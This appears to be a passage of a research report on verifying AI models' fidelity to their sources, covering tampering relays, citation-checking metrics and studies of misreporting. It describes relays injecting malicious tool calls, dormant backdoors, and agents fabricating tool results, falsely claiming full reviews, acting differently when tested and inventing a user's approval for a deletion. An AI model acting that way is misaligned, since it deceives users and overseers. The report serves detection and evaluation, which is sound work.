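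The researchers repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later for 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, 19 neither time, five only the first time, and two only the second. Some of these seven changes were probably noise. Three of the five lost flags were based on differences of less than 9 points, and one of the seven changes disappears if both rounds use the same statistical correction.

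Other changes were too large to dismiss so easily. One relay matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round, so a single test then would have shown nothing wrong, but it fell 24.8 points behind in the second. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. Wu and colleagues consider this consistent with part of the traffic going to a model with older knowledge, but they could not identify the model.

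The accuracy test can also miss a substitution. The researchers simulated a relay that answered 25% of GPT-6 Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. The test flagged only 4% of those simulations, but it flagged all of the simulations in which Luna answered every request. A cheaper substitute might misreport more documents than the model the customer paid for, even if no one intended a particular distortion.

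To look for malicious additions, the researchers requested code and installation help, then screened 3,332 responses for signs such as lookalike package names and unexpected web addresses. They read every flagged response and could not confirm an injection in any of them. If the responses were independent, the rate of confirmable injections would be below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. However, the responses came from only 20 services, so independence is a generous assumption.

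Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the requests had explicitly forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a dummy tool that the researchers had included but never ran. The official services returned none, and the relays returned none in the second round. A relay might have altered the request or the answer, but the model behind it could also have failed to follow the restriction, or a conversion between data formats could have gone wrong.

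These were all standalone requests, with no tools, exposed passwords or long conversations, so the researchers would have missed a relay that tampers only when one of those is present. A relay might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Because the requests asked for knowledge or code, not for a report on a supplied tool result, the study could not show whether any relay would change a number, such as 6.1 to 5.1, on its way to or from the model.

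### Relays that altered tool calls

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu and colleagues, April 2026) studied 428 relays and found tampering. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's main counts: nine relays inserted malicious tool calls, 18 misused credentials that passed through them, and two used evasion that adapted to circumstances. A fixed set of standalone requests could miss such evasion.

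The two relay studies do not contradict each other. Nine out of 428 is about 2%. If 2% of all relays inserted malicious calls, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time:

(1 − 9/428)^20 ≈ 0.65

So even a perfect test of 20 relays would probably find nothing. The sample also wasn't random. Wu and colleagues included only services with an English interface that accepted a credit card or PayPal, and all their requests came from the United States. They consider their result compatible with attacks found in tests that used tools and credentials.

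A relay's traffic can be at risk even if its operator is honest. In March 2026, someone released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for running relays. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. This is a confirmed compromise of software that sits between agents and models, but the known harm was theft rather than altered reports.

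Criminals who control a relay have reason to prefer stealing credentials, which they can use or sell at once. Distorting a potassium result would benefit only someone with an interest in that patient or hospital. Such an attack could be much rarer than credential theft and still matter, and a survey that counts malicious tool calls would miss it. A direct test would send the same known payload many times through a relay and to the official service, then compare both sets of reports with the payload. The official service's reports provide a baseline, since an untampered model will also sometimes misreport the payload.

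## How is a claim checked against the source it cites?

A person can compare one potassium report with its payload in a few seconds, but a research agent's report may contain hundreds of cited sentences, so researchers have automated the comparison. The software splits the report into claims, fetches the source each claim cites, and tests whether the source entails the claim. A compromised model can influence its own check if any of these steps relies on it.

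### Pairing claims with citations

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically, and most later work uses its measures. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one claim, which is simple, but a sentence can contain several facts. Suppose an answer says "Potassium this morning was 5.1, flagged high" and the source gives a different value but the same flag. A verifier that gives one verdict per sentence has to reject the whole sentence, even though the flag is correct.

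Splitting an answer into smaller pieces shows more precisely where an error is, but the pieces can lose their meaning. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) discusses an answer about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The answer cites sources for the words "novel" and "the choice", where the reader hardly needs them, but none for "three months", which is what the question asked for. To check "three months", a verifier must first restore the full claim that Gabby was in a coma for three months.

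The next step is to decide which claims need a citation. Gao and colleagues found that almost every sentence did, apart from remarks like "I'm happy to help". Hirsch and colleagues use a language model to identify sentences that don't need a citation, then discard them. A false claim discarded at this step is never checked, so the filter should discard fewer sentences when the author isn't trusted.

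The next step is to match each remaining claim to its citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, extract the citations with a parser, a rule-based program that uses no language model. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. People often cite this way, but the rule can also attach a source to a sentence it was not meant to support. Hirsch and colleagues instead ask a language model which citations belong to which sentence. This handles irregular writing better but adds another judgment that can be wrong.

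### Fetching the source and finding the passage

The verifier must get the source independently of the model's report. Onweller and colleagues download every cited web page themselves, then test whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts. In their tests, citations passed the link and topic checks much more often than the fact check, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a claim is right.

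A web page can change after an agent reads it, and a laboratory query repeated later may return a newer sample. It is safer to check a claim against a copy that the application saved when the payload arrived. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) used 1,062 source documents frozen in a single snapshot with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Any edit to the text changes the hash, so recording the hash before the model answers lets someone confirm later that the copy is unchanged.

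Long sources are also a problem because the relevant sentence may be hard to find. Gao and colleagues divided their sources into 100-word passages, which people can also check easily. Chaganti's verifier scores the claim against one passage of the source at a time and keeps the highest score. This favors the model, because one passage that seems to agree is enough even if another contradicts the claim. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters for the topic test, so it can miss relevant text further down.

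Hirsch and colleagues ask a language model to copy every passage that supports the claim. Their software then checks that each passage appears word for word in the source and that the passages together entail the claim.

We can write the entailment test as a function φ that returns 1 if the source entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, most verifiers produce a probability, and a cutoff turns it into a verdict. Chaganti used a cutoff of 0.5 and repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7. The share of supported claims changed, but the comparisons between set-ups held. Two support rates are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same verifier with the same cutoff.

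### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. In Gao and colleagues' definition, a claim s with a set of citations C scores

recall(s) = 1 if C ≠ ∅ and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The verifier checks each claim against all the passages it cites together, so two sources can support a claim that neither supports alone. A claim with no citation scores 0. The report's citation recall is the average score over its claims.

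Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support to the claim they are attached to. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the claim by itself and the other citations support the claim without it:

φ({c}, s) = 0 and φ(C ∖ {c}, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Two sources that each support the whole claim both score 1, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise writers for giving extra evidence.

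Suppose a report makes eight claims and attaches ten citations to them. The sources fully support six of the claims, so citation recall is 6/8, or 75%. Those six claims have eight citations, one of which is irrelevant. The other two claims have one citation each, and neither citation counts because its claim isn't fully supported. That leaves seven citations that count, so citation precision is 7/10, or 70%.

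Neither measure gives credit for partial support, so if a source supports most of a claim but not all of it, both the claim and the citation score 0. Gao and colleagues note that their entailment model can't detect partial support, which makes the automatic precision score lower than the human one.

Some papers use the same names for different measures. Chaganti's citation recall is the share of papers on a reference list that the agent cites, so a report could score 100% and still misrepresent every paper on the list.

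The table below applies Gao and colleagues' measure of citation recall to the potassium reports from the first section, assuming that the verifier makes no mistakes and that every claim has a single citation, to the laboratory's payload. With one citation per claim, citation precision equals recall.

| Kind of report | Recall, split into single facts | Recall, split into sentences |
|---|---|---|
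| Faithful | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Fabrication (a normal repeat sample) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Alteration (5.1 for 6.1) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Omission (no note about spironolactone) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Misattribution (last admission) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Slant ("only a touch high", "its usual line") | 1 to 3 of 3 (33–100%) | 0 to 2 of 2 (0–100%) |

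The misattributed report loses credit for two facts because the payload supports neither the value nor the flag for the last admission. The slanted report's score depends on whether the verifier accepts "only a touch high" and "its usual line". The report with the missing note gets a full score.

These scores give every claim equal weight, however serious an error in it would be. If the altered potassium value were one of 40 claims in a discharge letter and the other 39 were right, recall would be 97.5%. That average is useful for comparing products, but when a model may be compromised, someone should examine each claim that fails, because an attacker may need to alter only one.

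### Matching text and numbers

The cheapest way to check a claim is to search the source for the claim's words or numbers. *HALLMARK* (2026), which examines tools for verifying citations, puts the cost of rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per entry. A single call to a language model costs about a hundred times as much, and an agentic version costs two to five times more than a single call.

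Text matching works well for quotations, dates and laboratory values, but it can still produce false matches. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), a study of where models get their answers, reports that its software matched "1982" inside "1982-83". A careless search for 6.1 would also match 16.1. Text matching can also miss a claim that reports the source faithfully in different words.

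*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones, which is too many wrong rejections for general text. A mismatch is a much better reason to stop when a field must repeat a laboratory value exactly.

### Small models and large judges

Small entailment models are trained to classify whether a document supports a claim. The best known come from *MiniCheck* (2024), whose 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at the time at 1/400 of the cost. Since 2023, the AI company Vectara has used another, HHEM, to rank language models by how often they add unsupported material. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe that ranking in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, along with a newer judge they developed because existing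 detectors had limitations.

The usual comparison is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which tests whether a verifier can tell if a document supports a statement. Its test set has 29,320 claims with human labels, from 11 datasets. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

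Random guessing scores 50%. In mid-November 2026, the highest published average was 79.45%, from the model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three models and is sold by a company they founded, scored 79.51%, effectively a tie. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, from 2024, scores 77.4%, and a model with only 1 billion parameters scores 78.1% in *ThinknCheck* (2026). The top score has therefore risen by only about two points in two years.

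Errors in the human labels may be part of the reason. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 behind LLM-AggreFact. They judged 9.1% of the labels ambiguous and 6.7% wrong. After they corrected or removed these, every verifier they ranked scored higher, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. A verifier that scores 79% on a benchmark may therefore be somewhat more accurate than that. However, they looked for bad labels mainly where large models disagreed with the label, so their corrections could favour large models.

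The study also found that small models fell behind on claims that combine several facts, such as George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. The best verifier tested was o1, an older OpenAI model, given nine worked examples in its instructions.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), by Do Rosario and Atef of the AI company CustomGPT.ai, gives the clearest recent comparison of cost. They gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text.

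| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims it accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.048 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The sample is too small to distinguish the four verifiers by balanced accuracy. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra at low effort accepted 14.1%. Someone checking a suspect model would care most about this error rate, and might well pay 187 times as much for GPT-6 Astra. The mixed system, which sends GPT-6 Astra the claims Jev is unsure about, saves money, but sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well.

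A verifier's accuracy on one kind of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *ThinknCheck* found that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where it scored 50.0%. When *PremiseCheck* (2026) used the same model to look for factual errors in reviews of research papers, the system's score fell from 63.0 to 54.0, where chance is 50. Yet *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter verifier, a standard entailment model and GPT-4o separated SciFact's supported and unsupported claims about equally well. Size alone doesn't explain these results, so a hospital would have to test a verifier on its own laboratory reports.

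An altered potassium value in a long, otherwise correct letter would be hard for most of these verifiers to catch. The closest match in LLM-AggreFact is a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences, 57 of which are unsupported, typically because one detail is wrong. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of these, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time.

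### What a flag is worth

Across all 11 datasets, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. At those rates, the system would catch about 39 of the 50 and miss 11. It would also flag about 172 of the 950 supported claims, so fewer than one flag in five would be a real error:

39 / (39 + 172) ≈ 0.18

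A human reviewer would have to sort through the flags, and people also disagree. Gao and colleagues' automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Hirsch and colleagues' procedure has a harder task, because it also identifies the kind of citation mistake, and it matched the final human label on 76% of 50 sentences. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 between the procedure and the final human labels, and 0.71 between two human annotators before a third settled their disagreements. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The procedure agreed with the final labels nearly as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high enough to make a single verdict conclusive.

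### Real quotations can support false claims

Some providers return exact positions in the source along with each citation. Onweller and colleagues mention Anthropic's Citations API, which links passages of an answer to character positions in the documents supplied. An application can confirm such a citation with its own copy of the document. If d(i, j) is the text between positions i and j, and q is the quotation, the test is

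d(i, j) = q

This test needs no language model and gives the same answer every time. Passing it shows that the quotation appears in the cited source, but not that the claim follows from the quotation.

Suppose the report dates the potassium reading of 6.1 to the last admission and cites "6.1 mmol/L" in this morning's payload. The claim is false even though the quotation is accurate. A quotation can also mislead by leaving out the words around it. If the laboratory's note had been "do not stop spironolactone before calling us", a model could quote "stop spironolactone" exactly, and the quotation would seem to support the report's advice even though the laboratory advised the opposite.

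A verifier should test the claim against both the quotation and the text around it. Hirsch and colleagues test each extract against its whole source document and use a separate label for extracts that are misleading without their context.

The application should also repeat the position test itself. A relay that can change the answer can also change the quotation and its positions, and if the model generates these as text, either may be wrong.

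### Support and reliance

Even a correct citation may not show where the model got its answer. Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. It may have read the answer there, or it may have known the answer already and then looked for a document that agreed. The output is identical. They call the second case post-rationalisation. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. (This is narrower than fidelity, which doesn't depend on what caused the statement.)

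Researchers tested for post-rationalisation by taking short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", from the answers of Command R+, a model from Cohere. They added each phrase to a document that gave no real support for it, then asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was on a relevant topic but the model had not cited it before.

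Wallat and colleagues summarise this result by saying that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, which seems too strong. The experiment measured how often a planted phrase led one model to cite a document, not how many ordinary citations are unrelated to the answer. The model could have taken its answer from a good document and also cited the one containing the planted phrase.

Abbas and colleagues ran a more direct test on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the new number showed that the model had used the passages, and an answer with the old number showed that it had relied on memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims from memory,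 about as often as to claims from the passages.

The rate also depended on how implausible the new date was. For the largest model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. Some of the claims counted as memory may therefore come from a model that processed the passage but discounted the new date as implausible.

Entailment models were no better than chance at telling claims made from memory from claims drawn from the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This doesn't fit their own experiment, in which they had removed the old number from every passage, though it is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the source and the model's memory usually match. On one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number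 in the claim. A simple search for the number would have caught all 35, yet the entailment model scored them slightly higher on average than the claims from the passages. This is a good reason to compare the numbers in a potassium report separately rather than rely on an entailment model to check them.

It is harder to measure whether a model relied on a source than whether the source supports the claim. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information, asks the question again several times, and counts how often the answer stays the same. The paper notes that this measures whether the answer depends on the information, not what happens inside the model. For example, if the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway, removing the document doesn't change the answer, even if the model read it. Abbas and colleagues had some success comparing the probability a model gives a number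 with and without the passages. However, flagging claims on that basis introduced more errors than it removed, and many commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

If a verifier could perfectly check whether the payload supports a report, a doctor reading a single report wouldn't need to know whether the model had relied on the payload. A verified report of 6.1 would match the payload either way. Reliance matters more when someone uses a model's past record to decide whether to trust its next report.

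Suppose a compromised model describes every potassium result as normal. For most patients that is true, so those reports would pass a grounding check with a correct citation. The check would find no errors until a patient had a high reading, such as 6.1. A substitution test could reveal the problem sooner. The tester would change a normal result to 6.1 in a test copy and see whether the report changed too. The test would still miss a backdoor if the tester never supplied the trigger.

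A hidden instruction like Grok's raises a similar concern, since it could lead a model to start with a conclusion and cite only the pages that support it.

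## How often do ordinary models misreport documents and tools?

Ordinary models misreport their sources often enough that their errors can hide tampering by a compromised model. In recent tests, the share of faulty reports ranged from well under 1% to more than half, depending on the task and what the testers counted as an error.

Suppose an attacker makes a model misreport one extra claim in every 100. A tester checks claims from the suspect model and from an untampered copy, then compares their error rates, p′ for the suspect and p for the copy. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of claims the tester needs from each model is roughly

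n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

If the attack raises the misreporting rate by one percentage point, n is about 2,300 when the untampered copy misreports 1% of claims and about 39,000 when it misreports 50%. The formula assumes independent claims and a perfect verifier, so a real test would need a larger n. It also assumes that the attack is active during the test, but a backdoor might be inactive then.

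### Citations to web pages

Onweller and colleagues made the broadest recent measurement of how often ordinary models misreport documents. They gave 14 models 130 research questions from two public benchmarks. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. The table shows the results of the link, topic and fact checks.

| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
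|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
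| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The other three models, which anyone can download, often failed to produce a cited report.

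The paper's last measure, "factual accuracy", is closer to what we call fidelity. A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it, doesn't mention it, or leaves it uncertain. A true claim with the wrong link therefore fails, so GPT-5.4's score of 48% doesn't mean that about half of what it wrote was false.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make before writing. Each figure below is the share of claims that the cited page supported.

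| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was about 42 percentage points (written as "42%" in the paper's summary), with a drop of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, since a model with more pages in front of it has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one.

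That seems plausible, but the parser's rule for uncited sentences may also contribute, because a report that cites less regularly as it gets longer would score lower even if the model had read every page correctly. The paper gives percentages but not the number of citations in each setting, and the two-call figures may be based on rather few.

A model's error rate can change with its settings, even when its weights stay the same. Raising the call limit from two to ten lowered GPT-5.4's support rate by 33 points. A company comparing this month's reports with last month's could easily mistake a new search setting for tampering, or the reverse.

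### What the citation scores leave uncertain

A language model judged both topic and support. The topic test had a 5,000-character limit, which probably caused some relevant pages to fail. The researchers calibrated the judge for the support test by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand, a small sample for a benchmark of this size.

A judge's mistakes can move the scores a long way. If it accepts a share a of the supported claims and catches a share c of the unsupported ones, the measured support rate m relates to the true rate t as follows:

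m = a × t + (1 − c)(1 − t)

If a and c were 81.9% and 77.2%, as for Hobbs and Hinson's verifier, a measured 38.9% would mean a true rate of about 27%, and a measured 76.8% would mean about 91%. The real judge's error rates could be quite different, so these figures aren't corrections to the table, but they suggest that its ranking is more reliable than its exact percentages.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the table and may cite more carefully, but there are still signs of the same weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its November model, Mythos 5.2, in biology exercises. One recurring failure was "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance", which seems similar to giving a working link to a page that is only on the right topic.

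### When a tool fails quietly

Suppose the laboratory's system returns a message that the doctor's query succeeded, but the potassium field contains only the word "redacted". A careful assistant would tell the doctor that no value came back. Sethi and colleagues tested how often a model does this, using 1,024 items about fictional internal systems for banking, stock control, medical results and 13 other kinds of record. In every item the model had to call a tool, and the tool returned nothing usable however often the model retried.

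The main result covers the 688 items in which the tool's description included the requested value. In the other 336, the description didn't include it, so a model could truthfully say that the tool didn't offer the value, but the AI judge tended to treat this as an invented excuse. A human annotator who reviewed ten such verdicts agreed with none of them.

The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest responses to 97 of the 688 items (14.1%). "Dishonest" here covers fabrications (96 of the 97) and unfaithful refusals, regardless of intent. The rate varied greatly by type of failure, as the following table shows. Each row is based on 86 responses.

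| What the tool returned | Did the tool signal a failure? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A "redacted" label in place of the value | No | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | No | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable data | No | 18.6% |
| Data without the field requested | No | 14.0% |
| An empty result | No | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| A server error | Yes | 0.0% |
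| A timeout | Yes | 0.0% |

When the tool's output said that it had failed, the model always reported the failure. When the output indicated success and the model had to infer that something was wrong, it often answered anyway. The two zero rates come from a combined 172 responses, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

The fabrication label, and so the 14.1% figure, covers errors that would do very different amounts of harm. A model that answers "the potassium is [REDACTED]" counts as fabricating, although no doctor would act on that answer. Answering "4.2" also counts, and is much worse because a doctor could act on it.

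The system prompt also affected the rate. The 14.1% came from a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and the rate was 10.2% without that instruction. It was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents, although that test used a slightly different procedure. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine such toolkits, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails.

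Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a larger model from the same family judged its responses, with only 30 of those verdicts checked against a human's. The researchers also ran a smaller comparison on three other models, including two open-weight models from OpenAI, and the same prompt sentence increased fabrication in all three. The rate probably varies by subject as well, because the paper's 95% interval, based on resampling the 16 kinds of record, is 8–21%. If the 688 responses were independent, the interval would be only about 11.5–16.7%.

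### A status line and its limits

Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin the answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and they listed the situations that count as failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, or six of the 688. Ninety-two items improved and one got worse. Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it a named way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 4.5–6.5%.

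A program can read the line. When the model wrote FAILED, a separate judge found the rest of the answer honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of its responses, so a missing line is also a useful warning.

The model writes the OK or FAILED line itself, so a compromised model that changes 6.1 to 5.1 can write OK above the false value. It could also write FAILED above a good result that the attacker wants to keep from the doctor. The experiment tested neither case, because every payload in it was unusable. The instruction works on an ordinary model because that model is not set up to hide failures and reports them better when it has an approved way to do so. Even then, the line covers only whether retrieval worked, and the researchers saw some correct FAILED lines followed by a false explanation.

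Sethi and colleagues suggest that the software around the tool could instead turn silent failures into explicit errors before the model reads them. That would be a better place for the check because, even if the model misreported the error, the application would have its own record of the failure to compare with the model's report.

### When the model can see the failure

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the zeros in the table above. The study gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses, and in 28.3% they supplied details they could not have seen.

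Most of the difference comes from what the users in these tasks asked for. A fifth of the tasks were neutral, and the rest put the model under pressure, such as urgency, a forced choice between answers, or a request to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the false-success rate was close to zero on neutral tasks and 85% on forced-choice tasks. Forced-choice tasks accounted for 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in those models' average false-success rate. Each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the wording, but the neutral result agrees well with what Sethi and colleagues found for announced failures.

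A doctor who writes "just tell me, is it above or below 6?" forces a choice in much the same way. Busy people often ask questions like that, so the neutral rate is probably too optimistic for a hospital ward.

Telling models to be open about limitations reduced false success to 9.3%. Requiring four labelled fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8% and raised the share of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%. The model fills in these fields itself, as it does the status line. People annotated all 3,600 responses, which is a strength of the study, but the paper reports no check of agreement between annotators. Zhu and colleagues also included no tasks in which the tool worked, so they can't say how often the stricter format would lead a model to cast doubt on a good result.

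A fabricated result can remain in a file after the conversation ends. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that failed to download a file, invented its contents, saved them under the expected name and told the user that the download had succeeded. A second agent that opened the file later would find what looked like an ordinary document.

### Reviews that nobody finished

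An agent can also misreport how much of the material it read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model had access to all the files, which together were small enough for it to take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and nothing encouraged them to cheat.

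The researchers compared each final report with the log of the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. In total, 622 reports were misleading, or 55% of all runs.

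Every model did this, and the misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models within a family did not disclose their gaps more often. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate work to subagents increased the number of files read, but 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the omission.

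Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the files needed further review.

Smyth and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether each report disclosed the gap. They made the scenarios demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their 55% figure applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agent work in general. People do want to hand this kind of review over to agents, though.

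A citation check would almost never catch an agent that overstates how many files it read. If the agent reads 30 of 40 files and reports accurately on those 30, each finding has a real source that supports it. The agent's claim that it reviewed all 40 is false, but you can only show this by checking the log of tool calls. A compromised model told to ignore certain files could produce the same report, so an unread file is poor evidence of tampering unless the same kind of file repeatedly goes unread.

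### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish a system card, a long report on testing and safety, with most major releases, and some of these now cover misreporting. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.16% to 0.30% for other recent models and 0.46% and 0.59% for two older ones, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

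These rates are hundreds of times lower than the 55% in the file reviews, probably mainly because the tests count different things. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, across a wide mix of training tasks. Smyth and colleagues also counted cases where an agent didn't mention a gap, and they chose tasks likely to make an agent stop early.

A single model's score can vary widely with the choice of test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases on a test of code summaries, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. On another test, Sonnet 4.6 had a near-perfect score of 0.46%.

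Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another AI model probed for bad behaviour. One measure, input hallucination, covers inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages, which is very close to infidelity as defined here. Mythos 5.1 scored significantly better on it than earlier models. The scores allow comparison between models but don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

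Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The share was 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

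A few incidents from Anthropic's internal use would look like sabotage without context. In one, a system required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 invented a quotation from the user. In a few others, it replaced an internal web address with a nearly identical one that had the wrong ending. Anthropic puts the group of behaviours that includes the invented approval at under 0.01% of monitored completions, and the group that includes the altered addresses at under 0.001%. In the terms used for the potassium reports, the invented approval is a fabrication and the changed addresses are alterations. Anthropic found no sign of long-term deception behind either.

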